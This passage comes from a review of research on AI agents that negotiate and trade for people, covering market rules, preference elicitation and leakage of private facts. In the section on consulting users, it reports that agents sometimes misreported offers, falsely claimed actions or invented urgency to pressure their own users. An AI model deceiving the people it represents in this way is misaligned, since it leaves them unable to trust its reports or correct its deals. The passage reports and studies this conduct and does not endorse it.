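| Rule added to communication | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines or suspends cheats | 318 | 1,288 |
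| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
| Punishment by other agents | 189 | 685 |

The first 50 rounds best indicate joint value, since the later totals leave out whatever the saboteurs gained. In those first rounds, mediation raised the total by 13 percent. If both agents hand a trade to the mediator, software delivers both sides' goods, so neither can cheat. The service is free and takes one extra action.

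Four of the seven rules did worse than communication alone. Some of them destroy value directly. An agent that punishes another gives up 1 point to take away 3, so the pair loses 4. After a successful complaint, the filer loses 1 point and the cheat loses 5, but the victim receives only 3, so 3 points disappear. When an agent breaks a contract, the victim receives the whole penalty. Contracts seem to have lost value by discouraging trade instead. Over the whole run, agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 without any formal rule.

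The agents with a mediator completed only 8,330 trades and still earned the most, so the number of trades is not a reliable guide to value either. Ng and Shen ran each condition once, with a single model, so a difference of 13 percent could be due to chance. They also did not calculate the highest total the market could have reached, so it is unclear how much value the agents still lost with a mediator.

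## How much do agents need to know about the people they represent?

Most of the experiments so far gave each agent an exact point table. A real principal is more likely to type a few sentences about wanting a higher salary and not too much travel, and the agent has to guess the rest. If it guesses wrong, it can sign a deal that is efficient under its guesses but poor under the principal's actual preferences. Point-table benchmarks can't detect this loss because they treat the table as the principal's true preferences.

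### When a ranking is enough

An agent often needs much less than a full table. In the X/Y/Z example, knowing that A cares most about X and B about Y is enough, because each side can then take its favourite option on its own top issue. But a ranking does not help when both sides put the same issue first.

Suppose A and B are dissolving a joint business and must divide its land and timber, both of which they can split in any proportion. The land is worth 60 points to A and the timber is worth 40. To B, the land is worth 80 and the timber 20. Both rank the land higher, so their rankings don't show who should give some of it up. If they halve everything, each gets 50 points. If A instead takes all of the timber and one sixth of the land, A still gets 50 points and B gets about 67.

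This works because the two sides' trade-off ratios differ. The land is worth 1.5 times as much as the timber to A, and four times as much to B. Starting from the even split, A would give up as much as a third of the land to get B's half of the timber, while B would accept as little as an eighth. Any amount in between benefits both. The agents could find such a trade by asking A whether to give up a quarter of the land for half of the timber, and asking B whether to make the opposite exchange. Both would say yes, and the result would be worth 55 to A and 60 to B.

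The same reasoning covers any number of divisible issues. If issue *k* is worth *a*_k points to A and *b*_k to B, every efficient division has a cutoff *t*. A gets the whole of each issue for which

*a*_k / *b*_k > *t*,

B gets the whole of each issue whose ratio is below *t*, and A and B split only issues whose ratio equals *t*. Rescaling one side's points doesn't change which divisions are efficient, so the two sides don't need a common scale.

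Rough estimates can be good enough. The table shows what might happen if A's agent misjudges A's weights. In each row, both agents expect the trade to benefit their principals, given what each believes about its own principal.

| A's weights for land/timber, as its agent sees them | Trade, starting from the even split | Real points A/B |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 (correct) | A gives a quarter of the land for half of the timber | 55/60 |
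| 70/30 | A gives a fifth of the land for half of the timber | 58/56 |
| 85/15 | A gives half of the timber for a tenth of the land | 36/52 |

The agent that believes 70/30 exaggerates how much A cares about the land, but it still trades in the right direction. A even does slightly better, because the agent holds out for better terms. The agent that believes 85/15 thinks land matters relatively more to A than to B, so it gives away the timber. Its deal is efficient by its own table, but either of the other two trades would be better for both principals.

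Researchers studied how to ask people about their preferences long before language models could negotiate. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* distinguishes value queries, in which a person assigns a number of points to a contract, from comparison queries, in which the person says only which of two contracts they prefer. The question about land and timber is a comparison query. A neutral mediator asks the questions to find a contract close to the Pareto frontier, not to learn anyone's full preferences.

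Selective questions save the most effort when the value of one item depends on which others come with it. A bidder for ten such items would have to value 1,023 bundles to describe its preferences completely. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, studied auctioneers that ask only for the valuations they need. As the number of items grew, the share of the full valuations that these auctioneers collected fell toward zero. Bidders could also give approximate answers and refine them only when necessary. A language model acting for a bidder could in principle ask the bidder these questions in ordinary conversation, but it would have to turn loose remarks into comparisons that the auctioneer can use.

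*The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) reports that Baarslag and colleagues listed eliciting people's preferences among the main challenges to the adoption of negotiating agents, along with user trust and preferences that change over time. They considered unpredictable outcomes and opaque elicitation a major barrier, especially for non-specialists.

### What agents learned from short interviews

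Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well agents can represent people after a brief conversation. Employees at six offices of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, each brought in a book they wanted to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they like to read. A Claude agent then pitched, haggled and made deals for them on an open trading floor, so that everyone would take home a summer read they would enjoy.

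Participants also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings matched theirs on 61 percent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent put about 27 in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 for a random ranking. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

Agents that are right about their principals' preferences 61 percent of the time can still make many bad trades. Suppose two such agents swap books because each thinks its principal would prefer the other's. If their errors are independent, both principals would gain in 37 percent of swaps, only one would gain in 48 percent, and both would lose in 15 percent. The real odds were probably better, because participants were offering books they wanted to give away, and because an agent is less likely to be wrong when one book suits its principal far better than the other.

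Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they did not know enough about their participants. This finding may depend on how simple the trades were. In a book exchange, there is little to settle beyond who gets which book, so most possible errors are misjudgments of taste. Li and colleagues' agents negotiated five issues and lost a fifth of the joint value even though they had exact point tables.

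The researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an earlier and less controlled study, produced a similar result with secondhand goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend and could not consult the person it represented once trading began. The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel, and participants later exchanged the goods traded in one of them. In that market, agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total.

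The study had no efficiency benchmark. The 4,000 dollars is what buyers paid, which could be far more or less than what buyers and sellers gained, and there is no best possible set of trades to compare the 186 deals with. In one deal, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which shows how a single missing fact can spoil a purchase that otherwise fits a person's taste.

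Two of the markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus rather than Haiku.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
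| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price effects are large relative to the goods' median price of 12 dollars, but they only move value from one participant to another. For example, Opus sold a broken bike for 65 dollars, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for 38.

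The extra deals could have raised joint value, but the Opus agents may also have taken deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The totals don't clearly show that weaker models reduced trade. The all-Opus market in which people exchanged their goods had 186 deals, while the other three markets, two of which included Haiku, averaged about 199.

Participants did not reliably notice which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. If people can't tell when an agent has served them badly, their complaints will do little to correct errors in its information about them.

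Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they set in their interviews. These results are weaker evidence than the comparison between models because participants chose their own instructions, while the researchers assigned the models at random.

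In both studies, Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff. Colleagues who volunteer may tell Claude more and treat each other more generously than strangers in a commercial market would.

### Asking during the negotiation

An interview can't anticipate every choice that comes up later, so an agent may need to go back to its principal with questions. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that received their principal's exact preferences in the prompt with agents that had to learn them from a simulated user. The user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, answered questions before and during the negotiation and had to approve the final deal. The agent on the other side always had its own principal's preferences in its prompt.

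Across seven games and eight models, agents that had to ask their user earned 13.7 percent more for their own side. The gain was 35.8 percent when haggling over the price of one good and 25.9 percent when splitting 100 dollars. These are mainly gains in one side's share. Agents with a user also negotiated more aggressively overall.

In two of the games, agents could trade several kinds of items, such as food, water and firewood. They did about as well after learning the user's preferences through conversation as they did with exact values in the prompt. Payoffs were 1.0 percent higher in one game and 0.7 percent lower in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. But the simulated user had those exact values, while a person may never have thought about how much firewood is worth a litre of water.

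Most of the useful conversation may take place before the first offer. When the user answered the first questions normally and then sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", about half of the gain remained, at 7.0 percent. The gain disappeared when all of the user's replies were neutral.

Consultation also gave agents a chance to mislead the people they represented. In 14.3 percent of games, according to GPT-5.6 Sol's review of the transcripts, an agent misreported something to its own user, falsely claimed to have taken an action, or invented urgency to pressure the user. One agent told its user that the other side had offered 52 dollars when the offer was 48. The user's right to reject a deal offers little protection if the agent misdescribes it. Pan and colleagues found no correlation between this behaviour and payoffs, so users would be unlikely to discover it from their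 results alone.

### What an agent might give away

The more an agent knows about its principal, the more it can reveal to the other side. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, measured this risk in scenarios such as rental negotiations and consumer disputes. The agent receives facts it may share and private facts that an opponent could exploit. A language model that has never seen the private facts plays the opponent and tries to reconstruct them from the agent's reply. Leakage is

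*L* = Σ *w*_i *s*_i / Σ *w*_i,

where *w*_i is the severity of revealing fact *i*, from 1 to 3, and *s*_i runs from 0 if the opponent learns nothing about it to 1 if the opponent recovers it completely.

Suppose a tenant's agent must keep three things secret: the highest rent the tenant can pay (severity 3), the approaching end of the current lease (severity 2) and the tenant's fondness for the neighbourhood (severity 1). If a reply reveals the maximum rent and hints at the end of the lease, and the hint is scored 0.33, the leakage is (3 + 2 × 0.33)/6, or 61 percent.

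The table shows average leakage per reply and a score for how far the reply advanced the principal's task. The arrows show the effect of training the three small models with reinforcement learning against a simulated opponent.

| Model | Progress on the task | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% → 63% | 37% → 6% |
| Marin 8B | 51% → 62% | 57% → 13% |
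| Qwen3-4B | 52% → 60% | 58% → 19% |

In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. Prompting the models to reason about loyalty reduced Llama's leakage to 19 percent and GPT-5.5's to 16 percent, but it hardly helped Marin, and Claude's leakage rose slightly. The trained models mostly failed by saying too much, for example by supporting a legitimate request with a private fact that nobody had asked for.

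Training did not make the agents less useful, and leakage had almost no correlation with progress on the task among the trained models' replies. The agents also did not protect secrets by lying more often, as false or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1 percent of replies, at similar rates before and after training.

These results understate the drawbacks of discretion in a negotiation with several issues. Huang and colleagues designed the scenarios so that the agent never needed the private facts to complete its task, so their experiment can't show how much an agent gains from knowing more, or how much joint value is lost when it keeps quiet. An agent looking for a trade has to reveal something about its principal's priorities, if only through its offers.

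Some facts are much more dangerous to reveal than others. If A's agent in the X/Y/Z example says that X matters most, B's agent can propose the trade that gives each side 80 points. If A's agent also reveals that A would accept anything above 15, B's agent can hold out for a package worth 20 to A and 100 to B. B's agent can exploit A's priorities too, particularly if it knows them exactly. In the division of land and timber, if B knows A's weights, it can demand almost a third of the land for its timber and keep nearly all of the gain.

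An agent that guards everything would also fail its principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) requires a loyal agent to protect private information and refuse unauthorised requests without turning down its principal's cooperative ones. Agents too cautious to reveal or explore their priorities could miss the trade between X and Y.

Telling an agent more about the user also doesn't ensure that it will act on that information. In the financial-advice scenarios of Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 changed its recommendations in response to fake endorsements and false urgency, even though it had been given the user's cash constraints. Across all the scenarios with manipulated information, it chose the option supported by the genuine evidence 84 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52 to 59 percent for the small models before training.

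A mediator could use sensitive answers without passing them to the other side. In the land and timber example, A could tell the mediator that it would give at most a third of the land for half of the timber, and B could say that it would accept no less than an eighth. If the mediator proposed the midpoint, A would end up with about 56 points and B with about 58. But each side would have a reason to misstate its limit. If A claimed that its limit was a seventh, the midpoint would leave A with 62 points and B with 51. If A claimed a tenth, the mediator would find no trade, and both would stay at 50.
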